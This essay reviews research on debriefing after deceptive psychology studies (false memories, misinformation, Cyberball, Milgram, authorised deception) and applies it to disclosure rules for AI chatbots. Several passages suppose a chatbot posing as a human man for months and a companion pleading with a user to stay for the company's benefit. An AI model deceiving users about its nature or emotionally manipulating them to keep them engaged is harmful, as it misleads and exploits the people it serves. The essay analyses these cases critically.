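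Misinformation about vaccines raised vaccine hesitancy 14.3 percentage points above the placebo group. Among misled people who had already read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points above the placebo group, so the study left them more hesitant than if they had not taken part. The 5.9-point difference between the two misled groups was not statistically significant, so the debriefing may have removed some of the effect or none of it.

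The results for the election material were less clear. It did not change beliefs across the sample as a whole, but on several measures Republicans remained misinformed after the debriefing. In a separate study of 1,739 people, standard debriefings worked better against harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions north and south of the equator.

Clayton and colleagues then looked for a more effective debriefing. In one study, they debriefed participants earlier, immediately after the questions that measured the effect of the misinformation. This helped Democrats but not the sample as a whole, so earlier debriefing alone was not enough.

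Their next version kept the early timing and added a full fact-check. Participants also had to click "I affirm" beside a statement that they knew they had seen false information for the purpose of research. A second sentence denied the specific falsehood, for example, "There is no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab." In two experiments, with 2,789 and 1,983 people, this debriefing improved the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

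*Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports another experiment, with 896 Americans, that compared no debriefing, a standard debriefing, and a specific one containing fact-checks and links to sources. Only the specific debriefing significantly reduced belief in the false news, which suggests that the fact-checks are the useful part. The standard debriefing slightly reduced belief in true news, perhaps because a general warning makes people doubt whatever they have read.

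A dating site could cause the same trouble with a banner warning that some profiles are AI. The banner might do little for a user who is sure her own match is real, while making others suspicious of real people. Labeling the specific profiles that are AI avoids this.

### Debriefings that worked, and memories that stayed

Some researchers have found standard practice more effective than these results suggest. In 2023 Greene and Murphy published a follow-up of 1,547 people who had seen fabricated news stories about COVID-19 and then received a detailed debriefing. A week later, they had fewer false memories of the stories and believed the stories less.

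Murphy, Loftus and colleagues (2020), in *Fool me twice*, followed up 630 people six months after showing them fabricated political news. Greenspan and Loftus report that people who had gone through the study and its debriefing were less likely to fall for other fake stories later. It's hard to say how much of this was better judgement, because people can also avoid false stories by trusting fewer stories of any kind. Belief in true news dropped among the 896 Americans, for instance.

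Debriefing had its most striking success with false memories of childhood. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) asked relatives of 123 participants, almost always their mothers, for real events from when the participant was about five. The researchers added an invented story in which the child got lost in a shop and an elderly lady rescued them, using true details such as where the family shopped. Participants wrote down what they remembered, then discussed the events in two video interviews in which a friendly interviewer pressed them for more.

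By the end, 17 people (13.8%) reported remembering the invented event, and another 64 (52%) did not remember it but believed it had happened. The interviewer then said that one of the events was false and invited the participant to guess which. After revealing the answer, the interviewer explained that the researchers, not the mother, had made it up, and described how memories become distorted. The script called for a slow pace and an understanding tone.

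Minutes later, only 6.8% believed in the event. Three days later, 8% of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey believed in it. The comparison probably understates the change, since before the debriefing the interviewers had asked about belief only if a participant reported no memory. Greene and colleagues had no control group without a debriefing, but it's hard to think of anything else that would change so many people's minds in a few minutes.

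Memories faded more slowly. The share of people who reported remembering the event fell from 13.8% to 11% straight after the debriefing, and to 6% three days later. Of the 13 people who still remembered it after the debriefing, nine no longer believed it had happened.

Psychologists use the term "nonbelieved memories" for memories that people keep after they stop believing them. The developmental psychologist Jean Piaget remembered his nanny fighting off a man who was trying to kidnap him. He learned as an adult that she had invented the attack, but he could still picture it. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which researchers persuaded people that they had once ridden in a hot-air balloon. After the debriefing, 38% of those who had formed the false memory kept it without believing it. One of them accepted his father's word that there had been no ride and added, "But I really still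 have images of the balloon".

After a debriefing, people can stop believing that an event happened and still seem to remember it, because they judge belief and memory differently. They decide whether the event happened partly from how plausible it is and what others say about it, and a debriefing changes both. The mental picture depends on details such as sounds and colours, and on how easily it comes to mind, which a debriefing doesn't change. In Greene and colleagues' study, the people who kept a false memory or belief had tended to describe the event as clearer and easier to recall. One person who still felt that it had happened attributed this to the interviews: "we've spent so much time talking about this memory".

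Greene and colleagues find nonbelieved memories fairly reassuring, because people act on what they believe more than on what they can picture. By that reasoning, a deceived chatbot user who learns the truth would stop planning to visit a man who does not exist, even if she can still picture his kitchen. Her case is harder in one respect. Unlike the balloon ride, her conversations did take place and she remembers them accurately, so the disclosure corrects only her belief about who was on the other side.

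In a 2021 study summarised by Greene and colleagues, Oeberst and colleagues used strong suggestion over three interviews to give people false childhood memories. They then taught participants how such memories arise, before fully debriefing them. The lesson reduced the share with false memories from 56% to 23%, but about 60% still accepted that the event had happened. As with the red jacket, people learned how such mistakes happen but did not conclude that they had made one themselves.

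In a study that Greenspan and Loftus cite, nearly 40% of the primary school children who took part still strongly endorsed a false memory of choking on a sweet or being abducted by a UFO after a debriefing. This gives some support to lawmakers who want more frequent reminders for minors, although a child who still holds a false belief after one explanation may need a better explanation rather than frequent repetition of the same one.

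### Believing the person who lied

In most debriefings, the person who corrects the lie also told it, or works with the people who did. Greenspan and Loftus cite David Holmes's 1976 warning that participants who learn of one deception may think the debriefing is setting up another. That suspicion would be reasonable, since Milgram's participants heard a second false story instead of the truth.

Miketta reports an argument based on a rule of ordinary conversation, that people generally assume others tell them what they believe to be true. A researcher who says "what I told you earlier was false" admits breaking that rule and asks the listener to rely on it again. The listener has two statements from the same source and no obvious reason to prefer the later one. On this view, some perseverance that looks irrational is a sensible response to an unreliable source.

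Little in the experiments suggests that participants often distrust the debriefing. None of the students given the firefighter files voiced any suspicion of it. In the study of 896 Americans, both kinds of debriefing made people see the study as more transparent and feel less manipulated. Greene and colleagues asked seven of the eight people who still believed in the invented event why they did. Four thought their mother or another relative was mistaken, and none chose the suggested answer that the interviewer was lying now. That is weak evidence, though, because they were on a video call with the interviewer, and few people will accuse someone of lying while talking to them.

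Researchers can also back up their correction. Greene and colleagues could say exactly where the false story came from, and the specific debriefing in the 896-person study linked to outside sources, so participants could check facts without relying on the researcher's word.

A chatbot that has posed as a human for a month and then announces that it is an AI may not be believed, like a researcher who admits to a deception, and it has no evidence to show. The user may take the announcement for a joke or a clumsy way of ending the relationship. A notice from the company, outside the conversation and in a different typeface, should be more believable, unless the user dismisses it as standard small print. A notice at the start avoids this problem because nobody has lied to the user yet. Greenspan and Loftus also report that warnings before misinformation generally work better than warnings after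 it.

### Changing a mind or giving the right answer

People can give the right answer after a debriefing without having changed their minds. Greenspan and Loftus describe a model by Scoboria and Henkel in which people whose memory is disputed weigh the quality of the correction against the strength of the memory, and the social drawbacks of disagreeing against the drawbacks of giving in. They may then reject the correction, defend the memory, give it up, or merely *comply*, agreeing aloud while privately keeping the memory. A questionnaire may not distinguish compliance from a real change of mind.

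The main doubt about the "I affirm" button is that it may have changed participants' answers without changing their beliefs. Clayton and colleagues required participants to endorse a sentence stating the correct answer, then measured their beliefs in the same short survey. Someone who suspects that the virus came from a laboratory could click the button to reach the end of the survey, then answer the next question to match what she had just affirmed. Clayton and colleagues leave open whether the change was sincere and whether it lasted.

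I think much of the correction was probably sincere, because fact-checks and named falsehoods have worked without an affirmation button. Students in the video study had nothing to affirm, and a week later most of those who had wrongly remembered a camera no longer did. The specific debriefing in the 896-person experiment relied on fact-checks and links. But we can't tell from these studies whether the button adds anything, since Clayton and colleagues always combined it with a fact-check. A clean test would give everyone the same fact-check and only half the button. A month later, a different researcher would ask about the subject, using questions that don't echo the affirmation.

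Greene and colleagues had a senior researcher who had not interviewed the participants send the follow-up survey, so that people would feel less need to please someone they had got to know. Belief in the invented event was as low in this survey as it had been in front of the interviewer. But 17% said they had definitely or probably gone along with the interviewer when they first discussed the event, so some of the people whose false beliefs the debriefing seemed to correct may only have been agreeing out of politeness.

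A chatbot company could easily add a button marked "I understand that this is an AI". A click would prove that the notice had appeared and the user had responded. The company could use that proof if the user later sued, whether or not clicking had affected what the user believed.

### How a one-line notice compares

The debriefings that worked best named the falsehood and gave the true account in its place. They usually also explained how the mistake had come about, and Clayton and colleagues' version required an acknowledgement. A notice that "this is an AI" does the first part well for a deceived user, because it tells her the truth and contradicts her exact mistake, much as the enhanced debriefing corrected the false belief about the camera.

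However, it doesn't explain how a program could ask after her sister by name, or why an intelligent person might believe it. Her reasons for believing in Daniel depend on both points. The New York and California rules also don't require her to respond. No experiment described here isolates the effect of the explanation or the acknowledgement, so the evidence doesn't show that either is essential.

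How much a user needs beyond a one-line disclosure probably depends on how much they have invested. Someone who has spent two minutes asking a shop's chatbot about a refund is in much the same position as the people who believed the toilet myth. That customer has no stake in the chatbot being human and few reasons for believing it is, so a plain correction should be enough. Someone months into a romance with a chatbot has thought of many reasons to believe it is human and badly wants them to be good ones. The experiments suggest that a single line is less likely to work in that case, and they mostly tested beliefs that were only a few minutes or a few weeks old.

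The most relevant finding for an informed user is that students who read a careful debriefing continued to misremember the red jacket, the one detail it left out. A notice that says only that her companion is an AI is therefore unlikely to correct a belief that the companion misses her.

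## Experiments on whether knowing the truth changes feelings

A debriefing can convince a student that the thief in a video did not take a camera. Its effect on someone the study has upset is harder to determine, because she may accept the correction and still feel bad. Psychologists have mostly tested this with exclusion and failure, because making a person feel left out or stupid takes only a few minutes.

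### A ball game that leaves people out

Cyberball, which psychologists introduced in 2000, is an online game of catch. The participant sees three cartoon figures on a screen, one of them hers. A script controls the other two, but she believes that people playing elsewhere do. In the friendly version, she gets about a third of the throws. In the other version, she gets the ball once or twice at the start, and then the other two throw it only to each other until the game ends, without insulting her or giving a reason.

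*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) found a large effect across 120 studies with 11,869 players. On the first thing researchers measured after the game, such as mood or a sense of belonging, players whom the script left out scored on average 1.36 standard deviations worse than the others (*d* = 1.36). By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the difference was still about 0.75.

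Miketta and Friese (2024), in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, tested whether a debriefing removes the hurt, which few researchers had checked. Of the 39 Cyberball studies from 2021 that they reviewed, 33 did not mention a debriefing or gave no details of it, and none reported whether it had worked.

Their two experiments involved 85 and 92 university students in Germany. Each student heard that the game was an exercise in mental visualisation and that the other players were students at two other German universities, which Miketta and Friese had invented. The game lasted about four minutes. Some students then rated their mood before reading the debriefing, and the others after.

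Miketta and Friese used the revised outcome debriefing, the form that had worked best against false beliefs about test scores. Students read on screen that there were no other players, that the universities did not exist, that a script had thrown the ball, and that chance had decided who would get it. To continue, they had to confirm that they fully understood this and that "I have not actually been excluded". Every student in the first experiment did so, and the second experiment used the same procedure.

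The table gives the average mood ratings. The two experiments used different lists of moods, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| | Left out, not yet debriefed | Left out, debriefed | Included, not yet debriefed | Included, debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mood, first experiment | 1.91 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.46 |
| Positive mood, second experiment | 2.67 | 2.83 | 3.17 | 3.26 |
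| Negative mood, first experiment | 1.60 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Negative mood, second experiment | 1.77 | 1.66 | 1.34 | 1.27 |

When Miketta and Friese combined the experiments, the gap in positive mood between left-out and included students was *d* = -0.65 both before and after the debriefing. The gap in negative mood was 0.77 before and 0.67 after. Left-out students who had read the debriefing reported slightly better moods than those who had not, but so did included students, so the gaps hardly changed. The game did not measurably lower self-esteem in either experiment, so there was no measured drop for the debriefing to reverse.

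Later the same day, students in the second experiment received an online questionnaire about the game. It asked, for example, how sad they had felt when they thought about it and how often they had wondered whether other people found them likeable. Only 52 of the 92 answered (57%). Half of them replied within about 11 hours of leaving the laboratory, but late replies raised the average to 42 hours. On a scale from one to five, the left-out students averaged 2.03 and the included students 1.61. Both averages are low, so the after-effect was mild. All the students had read the debriefing by then, so the follow-up can't show whether they would have felt worse without it.

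### What the small samples leave open

Each experiment had only about twenty students per combination of game and debriefing, which is few for measuring something as changeable as mood. Among the left-out students, those who had read the debriefing had a positive mood 0.27 standard deviations higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval from 0.15 lower to 0.69 higher). Their negative mood was 0.25 standard deviations lower (from 0.67 lower to 0.17 higher). These results are consistent with the debriefing having no effect or a moderate benefit.

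A full recovery in mood is much less plausible. Even at the favourable end of the confidence intervals, left-out students who had read the debriefing were more than 0.2 standard deviations worse off than included students on both kinds of mood.

The debriefing was also almost entirely dehoaxing. Apart from a psychologist's contact details, it included nothing meant to improve the students' mood, and those who rated their mood afterwards did so immediately. Miketta and Friese suggest that researchers follow the correction with an exercise that addresses the particular hurt, such as writing about times when one felt liked and part of a group. They did not test this, but it fits Holmes's distinction, since the debriefing was written for dehoaxing and did little desensitising.

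### Telling players before the game

A notice at the start of a chat is more like telling players the truth before the game. In *How low can you go?*, Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) tried to make exclusion so trivial that it would stop hurting. In their first experiment, they convinced some participants that they were playing against a computer. When the computer left them out, these participants reported about as much damage to their sense of belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence as those who thought humans had excluded them.

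In a second experiment, Zadro and colleagues also told some participants that the other players, whether human or computer, were only following a script. These participants had no reason to take the exclusion personally, since nobody had chosen it, but they still found it about as unpleasant as participants who weren't told about a script.

Other researchers have removed different reasons to mind being excluded. According to *Facing ostracism*, a study of players' facial expressions, people still feel left out when catching the ball costs them money and when they believe the other players belong to the Ku Klux Klan.

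Kipling Williams, one of the psychologists behind Cyberball, explains such results by dividing the response to exclusion into three stages. He argues that people first react by reflex to the slightest hint of exclusion, without considering who is doing it or why, because missing a real sign could have been disastrous for our ancestors. They then think about what happened and begin to recover. The third stage, resignation, follows only after months or years of exclusion, so researchers can't ethically produce it in a laboratory. If Williams is right, knowing that the other players are a script should do little to reduce the initial hurt but could help people recover.

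Hartgerink and colleagues found only partial support for Williams's prediction that circumstances, such as who the other players were, would affect the last measurement more than the first. Across all the outcomes studied, circumstances affected the first measurement at least as much as the last. The predicted pattern appeared only in studies of the four needs that Zadro and colleagues asked about. So the first sting is probably not quite as automatic as the theory suggests.

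Zadro and colleagues' 2004 experiments are good evidence that exclusion by a known computer hurts, but much weaker evidence that it hurts as much as exclusion by people, because they could easily have missed a modest difference. The experiments had 62 and 77 participants, divided among several conditions. In their meta-analysis, Hartgerink and colleagues calculate that a study would need 2,186 people to have a good chance of detecting the typical effect of circumstances on both the first and the last measure. The average study that tested such effects had 110 people, which gave it about an 8% chance of detecting one on the last measure.

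Later work with artificial partners is mostly consistent with the first of those conclusions. In *Beyond Attention* (2025), people felt excluded when a robot left them out, even though it was obviously not a person. The more excluded they felt, the less their psychological needs were met. But being left out did not automatically worsen their mood, so the effect was narrower than in the German experiments.

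*Real-life prosocial behavior decreases after being socially excluded by avatars, not agents* (2017) tested 45 students with a virtual-reality version of Cyberball in which either people or a computer controlled the other characters. Exclusion threatened the students' needs to a similar degree in both cases, but it made them less helpful afterwards only when people controlled the characters. If this result holds up in larger samples, knowing the truth may change how people act after being excluded without changing how much the exclusion hurts.

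Telling players that a script will leave them out also gives them a chance to prepare, but it is not clear that preparing helps. Jauch and colleagues, who ran four studies of this with 1,159 people, describe the earlier evidence as mixed on whether expecting exclusion makes it hurt less.

### False failure and frightening films

Miketta's doctoral thesis on debriefing also reports five experiments on threats to self-esteem, which she and Friese published as an article in 2019. Participants received false feedback about themselves, such as how intelligent or likeable they were. Those given bad feedback felt worse than those given good feedback or none, and they were quicker to see hostility in other people's behaviour. The debriefings did not undo these effects, some of which lasted for a day or longer.

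These results are less encouraging than those of the belief experiments with suicide notes, in which the revised debriefing worked well. One likely reason is that few people care how good they are at spotting a fake suicide note, whereas almost everyone cares about being clever and being liked. A participant who hears that she is neither may spend the next ten minutes remembering real occasions when she felt stupid or unwanted, and the debriefing does not make those memories false. Miketta and Friese also point out that nobody had shown that the suicide-note feedback upset anyone, so the success of that debriefing is weak evidence that debriefing can repair distress.

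The last part of the thesis involves no deception. Participants watched very distressing film clips, which researchers use to produce a mild and temporary version of post-traumatic stress. They knew they were watching a film, just as informed chatbot users know they are talking to a machine. Their symptoms fell sharply but had not completely gone after 20 days, and they still reported other after-effects of the study. Knowing that a feeling comes from a screen evidently does not stop it from lasting.

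### Treating a known computer as a person

People also respond socially to machines when nobody is trying to hurt or fool them. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist, largely by turning what users typed into questions. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he recalled that his secretary asked him to leave the room soon after she started using it. She had watched him work on the program for months, so she almost certainly knew it wasn't a real therapist.

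People tend to be more polite about someone's work when that person asks for their opinion than when a third party does. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer, then evaluated it on the same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave it better reviews, as if to spare its feelings. A second experiment, with 30 more people and a computer that spoke, had the same result.

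In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) review experiments in which people were polite to computers, applied gender stereotypes to them and returned their favours. They argue that people apply social rules "mindlessly", out of habit and without asking whether the rules make sense for a computer. They reject the explanation that participants sincerely thought the computers were human. On this view, a notice that says "this is a computer" could only help by making participants stop and think.

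Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, most of them young adults, and did not find the original effect. A desktop computer taught them facts about American culture, tested them on the facts, and praised its own teaching. In the original experiment, people who rated the computer on the same machine gave it 5.6 on average, while those who rated it on a different machine gave it 4.5. In the repeat, both groups gave it 5.7.

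Heyselaar suspects that people treat a machine socially only while it is new to them, and predicts that the effect will fade for chatbots too. She also raises the possibility that people now assume all computers are connected, and so were polite to both computers. The original groups had only ten people each, so the first result may have been partly luck. The computer in these experiments never called itself "I", so the results are weak evidence about a companion chatbot that remembers a user's birthday.

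Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people tried harder to please or engage an interviewer when they were told it was human than when they were told it was a computer.

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison, a meta-analysis of 146 studies that each compared a human partner with an artificial one that performed equally well. People were considerably less generous and helpful towards artificial partners (*d* of about -0.65), felt less moral obligation towards them (-0.38), and were less inclined to think that these partners acted intentionally (-0.71).

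Interactions with artificial partners did not feel reliably worse, though. They were 0.23 standard deviations less pleasant on average, but the confidence interval ran from 0.57 less pleasant to 0.12 more pleasant. People who were asked to imagine an interaction rated artificial partners well below humans on qualities such as empathy and rapport. In studies where the interaction took place, Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference, so people who are sure they could never warm to a chatbot may feel differently after talking to one.

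Placebos can also have an effect when patients know what they are taking. In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues gave people with irritable bowel syndrome pills and told them the pills were placebos, like sugar pills. After three weeks, 59% of these patients reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of patients who had received no pills but the same attention from staff. The patients rated their own symptoms and knew which group they were in, so some of the difference may reflect what they thought they ought to feel. The researchers had also told patients that placebos can produce real improvement, whereas a chatbot's disclosure comes with no promise that talking to an AI will help.

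### From minutes of hurt to months of comfort

The safest inference from Cyberball to chatbots is that a companion chatbot that suddenly turns cold after an update can presumably hurt a user who knows it is an AI. In Cyberball, a script that withholds a cartoon ball can hurt someone who knows it is a script. The chatbot user may even feel foolish for minding, because she knows nobody has rejected her. Telling her again that it is an AI is unlikely to help much.

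The rules on companion chatbots are mostly about comfort rather than exclusion. People may have evolved to overreact to exclusion, but that gives us no reason to think they overreact to kindness in the same way.

Miketta and Friese's experiments provide some evidence from included students, although these students were not the focus. They played a friendly game for four minutes, and some then learned from a debriefing that the other players were a script. If their good mood had depended on believing the other players were real, it should have fallen. In both experiments, included students who had read the debriefing were in a slightly better mood than those who had not. But each group had only about twenty students, so a small drop could have gone unnoticed, and students probably don't become very attached to someone who throws them a cartoon ball.

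The left-out student gets good news when she learns that nobody rejected her, whereas a woman who has been writing to "Daniel" for three months learns that nobody loved her. This bad news could upset her even though good news failed to cheer people up in the Cyberball experiments. Disclosure could well end her affection, or turn it into grief and anger, and the Cyberball results don't show which. It would do far less damage on the first evening, when she has little to lose.

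A user who already knows she is talking to a chatbot learns nothing new from being told. She is more like the participants who knew from the start that they were playing a computer, and knowing did little to protect their feelings. But they played for only a few minutes, when Williams's theory would predict reactions to be more automatic than considered. Someone with a companion chatbot has months to think about what it is. That could weaken her feelings, and in a three-week chatbot study that Heyselaar cites, people's ratings of intimacy fell with each conversation. She may also decide that she likes the chatbot anyway.

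*The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a proposal that people who spend a lot of time with AI systems gradually develop separate habits for dealing with them, instead of using the ones they have for humans. A user who had developed such habits would not mistake her chatbot companion for a person even for a moment, so a reminder that it is an AI would not correct any mistake. She could still be attached to it, in a way that has no exact equivalent among people.

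Cyberball researchers agree that a debriefing should relieve the bad feelings the game caused. It is less obvious that reminding people a companion chatbot is an AI should reduce their enjoyment of it. If a lonely man enjoys his evening conversations, knows he is talking to an AI and still sees his friends, a reminder that leaves his enjoyment intact has not failed. It fails only if he has become dependent on the chatbot, and experiments with a four-minute ball game can't show whether a reminder would help him then.

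## What deceived research participants say afterwards

Measuring mood minutes after a debriefing shows whether people still feel bad, but not what they think of the deception. Researchers have therefore asked former participants, sometimes months later, and most say they do not mind. Defenders of deception have relied on such answers since the 1960s, when Milgram sent a questionnaire to participants in his obedience experiments.

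### Milgram's questionnaire

About 800 people took part in Milgram's obedience experiments, and 659 replied to a follow-up questionnaire, according to The Independent. Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram* reports that 43% were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. People who had obeyed to the end answered much like those who had refused. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* adds that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all once it was over, though it had given some people depressing thoughts and nightmares.

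About 140 people did not reply. If all of them were sorry, roughly two thirds of the participants would still have been glad, but nearly one in five would have been sorry, instead of about one in eighty.

The replies are also hard to interpret because Milgram mailed the questionnaire with a report that explained the deception and why he had thought it necessary. For most participants, this was the first honest account. According to Russell, the experiments ran from August 1961 to May 1962. Milgram sent the report after they ended, so the earliest participants had waited at least nine months for it.

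Milgram also told participants they had helped in "the first efforts to understand" obedience scientifically. In *'Happy to have been of service'*, Haslam, Reicher and colleagues (2015) studied the replies and concluded that people were happy because the experimenter had convinced them they were contributing to a progressive cause. Reicher told The American Scholar that participants were "confused, ambivalent, even troubled" until Milgram persuaded them that the cause was noble.

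*New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) describes 91 conversations that the experimenter secretly recorded straight after the sessions, before the mailing. Of the 46 people who had obeyed to the end, 72% said at least once that they thought the learner had not really been harmed. Fewer than a quarter mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of all 91 used the word "science" or "scientific". These people were explaining why they had continued or stopped, not saying whether they were glad to have come, so the interviews don't contradict the questionnaire. But they do suggest that much of the pride in serving science came from Milgram's later explanation, and that participants' gratitude, though it may have been sincere, was partly for that explanation.

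Some participants stayed upset. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reviews the work of Gina Perry, a journalist who searched Milgram's archive and traced some of his participants. One had spent the night after his session in a cold sweat, afraid that he had killed the learner. Another, Herb Winer, a junior professor at Yale, was "boiling with anger" for days. Winer came to admire Milgram after learning the truth, but nearly fifty years later he still had not forgiven him. Brannigan concedes that Perry's evidence is anecdotal. Milgram's own check was also limited, because he invited only 120 former participants to see a psychiatrist, and 32 came.

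### How deceived students rate their experience

Milgram had no comparison group. Smith and Richardson (1983), in *Amelioration of deception and harm in psychological research*, surveyed 464 undergraduates who had taken part in psychology experiments that term, some of which used deception. The deceived students rated their experience more positively than the others did. Good debriefing seemed to remove the ill effects for students who felt an experiment had harmed them.

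Students who enjoy deception experiments may not enjoy being lied to, since these experiments are often livelier than the alternatives. A staged emergency, for example, is more fun than memorising syllables for an hour. The evidence on debriefing is also weaker than it looks, because the same students rated both the debriefing and the harm. A student who had forgiven the researcher may have rated the debriefing as better and the harm as smaller.

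Epley and Huff (1998) came closer to separating the effects of deception from those of the rest of the experience. They repeated an earlier deception experiment, which included negative feedback, and told only half the participants about the deception straight away. Participants reported little ill effect from the deception itself, but the negative feedback upset them.

In Boynton, Portnoy and Johnson's *Exploring the Ethics and Psychological Impact of Deception in Psychological Research* (2013), false instructions and false feedback did not damage participants' mood or their trust in psychological researchers, but unprofessional behaviour by the experimenter damaged both. The feedback result conflicts with Epley and Huff's, and with the experiments in which people given false bad news about their intelligence or likeability still felt worse after a debriefing. The harshness of the feedback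 probably matters. Still, the comparison with the unprofessional experimenter suggests that people can tolerate a false cover story from someone who otherwise treats them well.

Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, reviewed research on whether participants resent being deceived and found mixed results. Some students endorsed deception as scientifically useful. In another experiment, only the deceived participants called the study worthless, were annoyed by it and would not have recommended it to a friend. In a third, deceived participants were more depressed, hostile and anxious than others, but they did not question the study's scientific value or avoid later research. Hertwig and Ortmann suggest that the results differ partly because some deceptions were more severe than others. They also suggest that the students who don't resent deception may be those who expected it. If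 so, psychology students are a poor guide to how deceived chatbot users will react, because those users probably thought they were talking to a person.

A debriefing can improve these ratings. Oczak and Niedźwieńska (2007), in *Debriefing in Deceptive Research*, tested an extended debriefing that taught participants how the relevant deceptive practices work and how to recognise and deal with them. At the end of the study, these participants were in a better mood and thought better of research than those given a standard debriefing. They had learned something useful in return for being deceived. A company that has deceived a user could likewise explain how its chatbot convinced her that it was human. But the explanation might improve her opinion of the company without making her any better off, so her approval would be weak evidence that it had repaired the harm.

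### Suspicion after the truth

In Epley and Huff's experiment, participants who learned of the deception became more suspicious than those who did not, and were still more suspicious three months later. The researchers had deceived both groups, so the suspicion came from learning the truth. Researchers who never debrief participants could therefore keep their trust, although that trust would be misplaced.

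Suspicion can also fall on people who have deceived nobody. Hertwig and Ortmann describe a mock jury study in which one of the six jurors had a real epileptic seizure. A famous experiment on whether bystanders help had used a fake seizure, and three of the other five jurors said they had doubted that this one was real. The only person who helped promptly had never taken a psychology course. Two others joined in while looking around for hidden observers. Similarly, a woman who finds out that "Daniel" was a chatbot has good reason to be warier of her next match, even though he may be a real man.

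Suspicion doesn't always change behaviour. Hertwig and Ortmann found 14 conformity studies that compared suspicious participants with trusting ones, and in ten of them the suspicious participants gave in to the group less. In *Deception about study purpose does not affect participant behavior*, Rahwan, Fasolo and Hauser (2022) paid online workers according to the coin flips or die rolls they reported, which gave the workers a reason to cheat. Workers who had heard a false account of the study's purpose were about as honest as the others, even when the account was deliberately absurd and said the study was about "Juggling Clowns".

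In the same research, 78% of 1,209 workers said that researchers should be allowed to give a false purpose for a study. When Rahwan and colleagues paid them for correctly predicting other workers' answers, the figure was only 54%. Workers may have misjudged each other, or some may have had objections that they found easier to attribute to others than to state to the researchers paying them. Among the 132 workers who had never knowingly been deceived in a study, 31% expected deception to reduce their trust in researchers.

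People who lose trust may also be missing from later surveys. Rahwan and colleagues report that in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive* (2008), only about 55% of participants came back for a second study. There was weak evidence that deceived women were less likely to return than other women.

Surveys miss other effects because participants don't notice them. A student who was given a false test score and still thinks she is unusually perceptive will not report that belief as harm, because it seems true to her. Questionnaires detect resentment, distrust and a sense of having gained something well, at least among those who answer. Researchers need the belief and mood experiments to find the effects that participants don't notice.

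### Harm and wrong

Someone can wrong a person without harming her. A lodger who reads his landlady's letters and puts them back has wronged her, even if she never finds out and nothing bad comes of it. Milgram's questionnaire is therefore better evidence about whether he harmed his participants than about whether he wronged them.

In *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005) argue that deception wrongs participants by denying them the chance to decide whether to take part knowing the relevant facts. A debriefing may reduce the harm, but it cannot give them that choice back. Miller and colleagues compare debriefing to compensation for negligence, which pays for the damage but does not undo the violation of the victim's rights.

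Herrera's *Ethics, Deception, and ‘Those Milgram Experiments’* (2001) objects that critics have difficulty showing what is wrong with deception. Milgram's figures could support this objection, since most of his participants said they were glad to have taken part. But they said so when it was too late to refuse, and after reading his justification. Their answers make it more likely that many would have agreed if he had asked, but not that all would. In one survey that Hertwig and Ortmann cite, deception ranked second, after danger, among people's reasons for withdrawing from an experiment. Hiding a fact that would lead some people to refuse takes away a choice that matters to them.

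The distinction also explains how Winer could admire Milgram for what the experiment revealed and still refuse to forgive him for what he did to get the result.

### Agreeing beforehand to be misled

Researchers can avoid much of this wrong without giving up deception. They can tell people before enrolment that the study will mislead them about something, without saying what, which Miller and colleagues call authorised deception. Their suggested consent form states that the researchers "have intentionally misdescribed certain aspects of the study", that an independent ethics committee has found the main risks accurately described, and that participants will receive an explanation at the end. Wendler (1996), in *Deception in Medical and Behavioral Research*, had earlier called this "second order consent". William & Mary's *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* explains that, under some American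 research rules, a study involving deception now qualifies for exemption only if participants agree to the deception in advance.

Miller and colleagues describe two tests in which a vague warning about deception did not spoil the results by putting participants on their guard. In one, students expected electric shocks that never came, and those who had read that a few experiments involve deception were as anxious as the rest. In the other, 68 students judged responsibility in a rape case after half had read that "you may be purposefully misinformed", and the warning made no difference. Hertwig and Ortmann found that more concrete warnings, such as telling people that the researchers would deceive them, tended to change behaviour. Researchers may therefore have to choose between warning people clearly enough to get their consent and protecting the data.

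### Choosing a companion's fiction

A company could argue that users of its companion chatbot have authorised the fiction in the same way. A woman who downloads an AI companion, names it Theo and asks it to talk like a ship's doctor has agreed to the pretence before it begins. She knows that there is no ship and no doctor, so she is no more deceived about them than the reader of a novel. The research participant can still be taken in, because he knows that something is false but not what it is.

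But she has agreed only to the story she chose. When Theo says, "Don't go yet, I'll be lonely," she may take it as a line from the story. She may also believe that something in the program really is lonely, or not realise that the company wants her to keep talking, and she did not agree to be misled about either. In authorised deception, an ethics committee checks that the researchers are hiding no important risks, and they eventually explain what was false. A companion's user normally has neither protection. A study also ends, whereas what she agreed to on the first evening, perhaps out of curiosity, could last for years.

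In another way, the companion's fiction is easier to justify than a researcher's. Miller and colleagues quote Clifford Nass, who defended computers that simulate human responsiveness by pointing out that we teach children to deceive and that "it's called being polite or social". They answer that people usually justify polite lies as good for the person who hears them, whereas researchers deceive participants for the benefit of science. Theo's stories are at least partly for the user, who asked for them. His plea that she stay is harder to defend this way, because the company profits from it.

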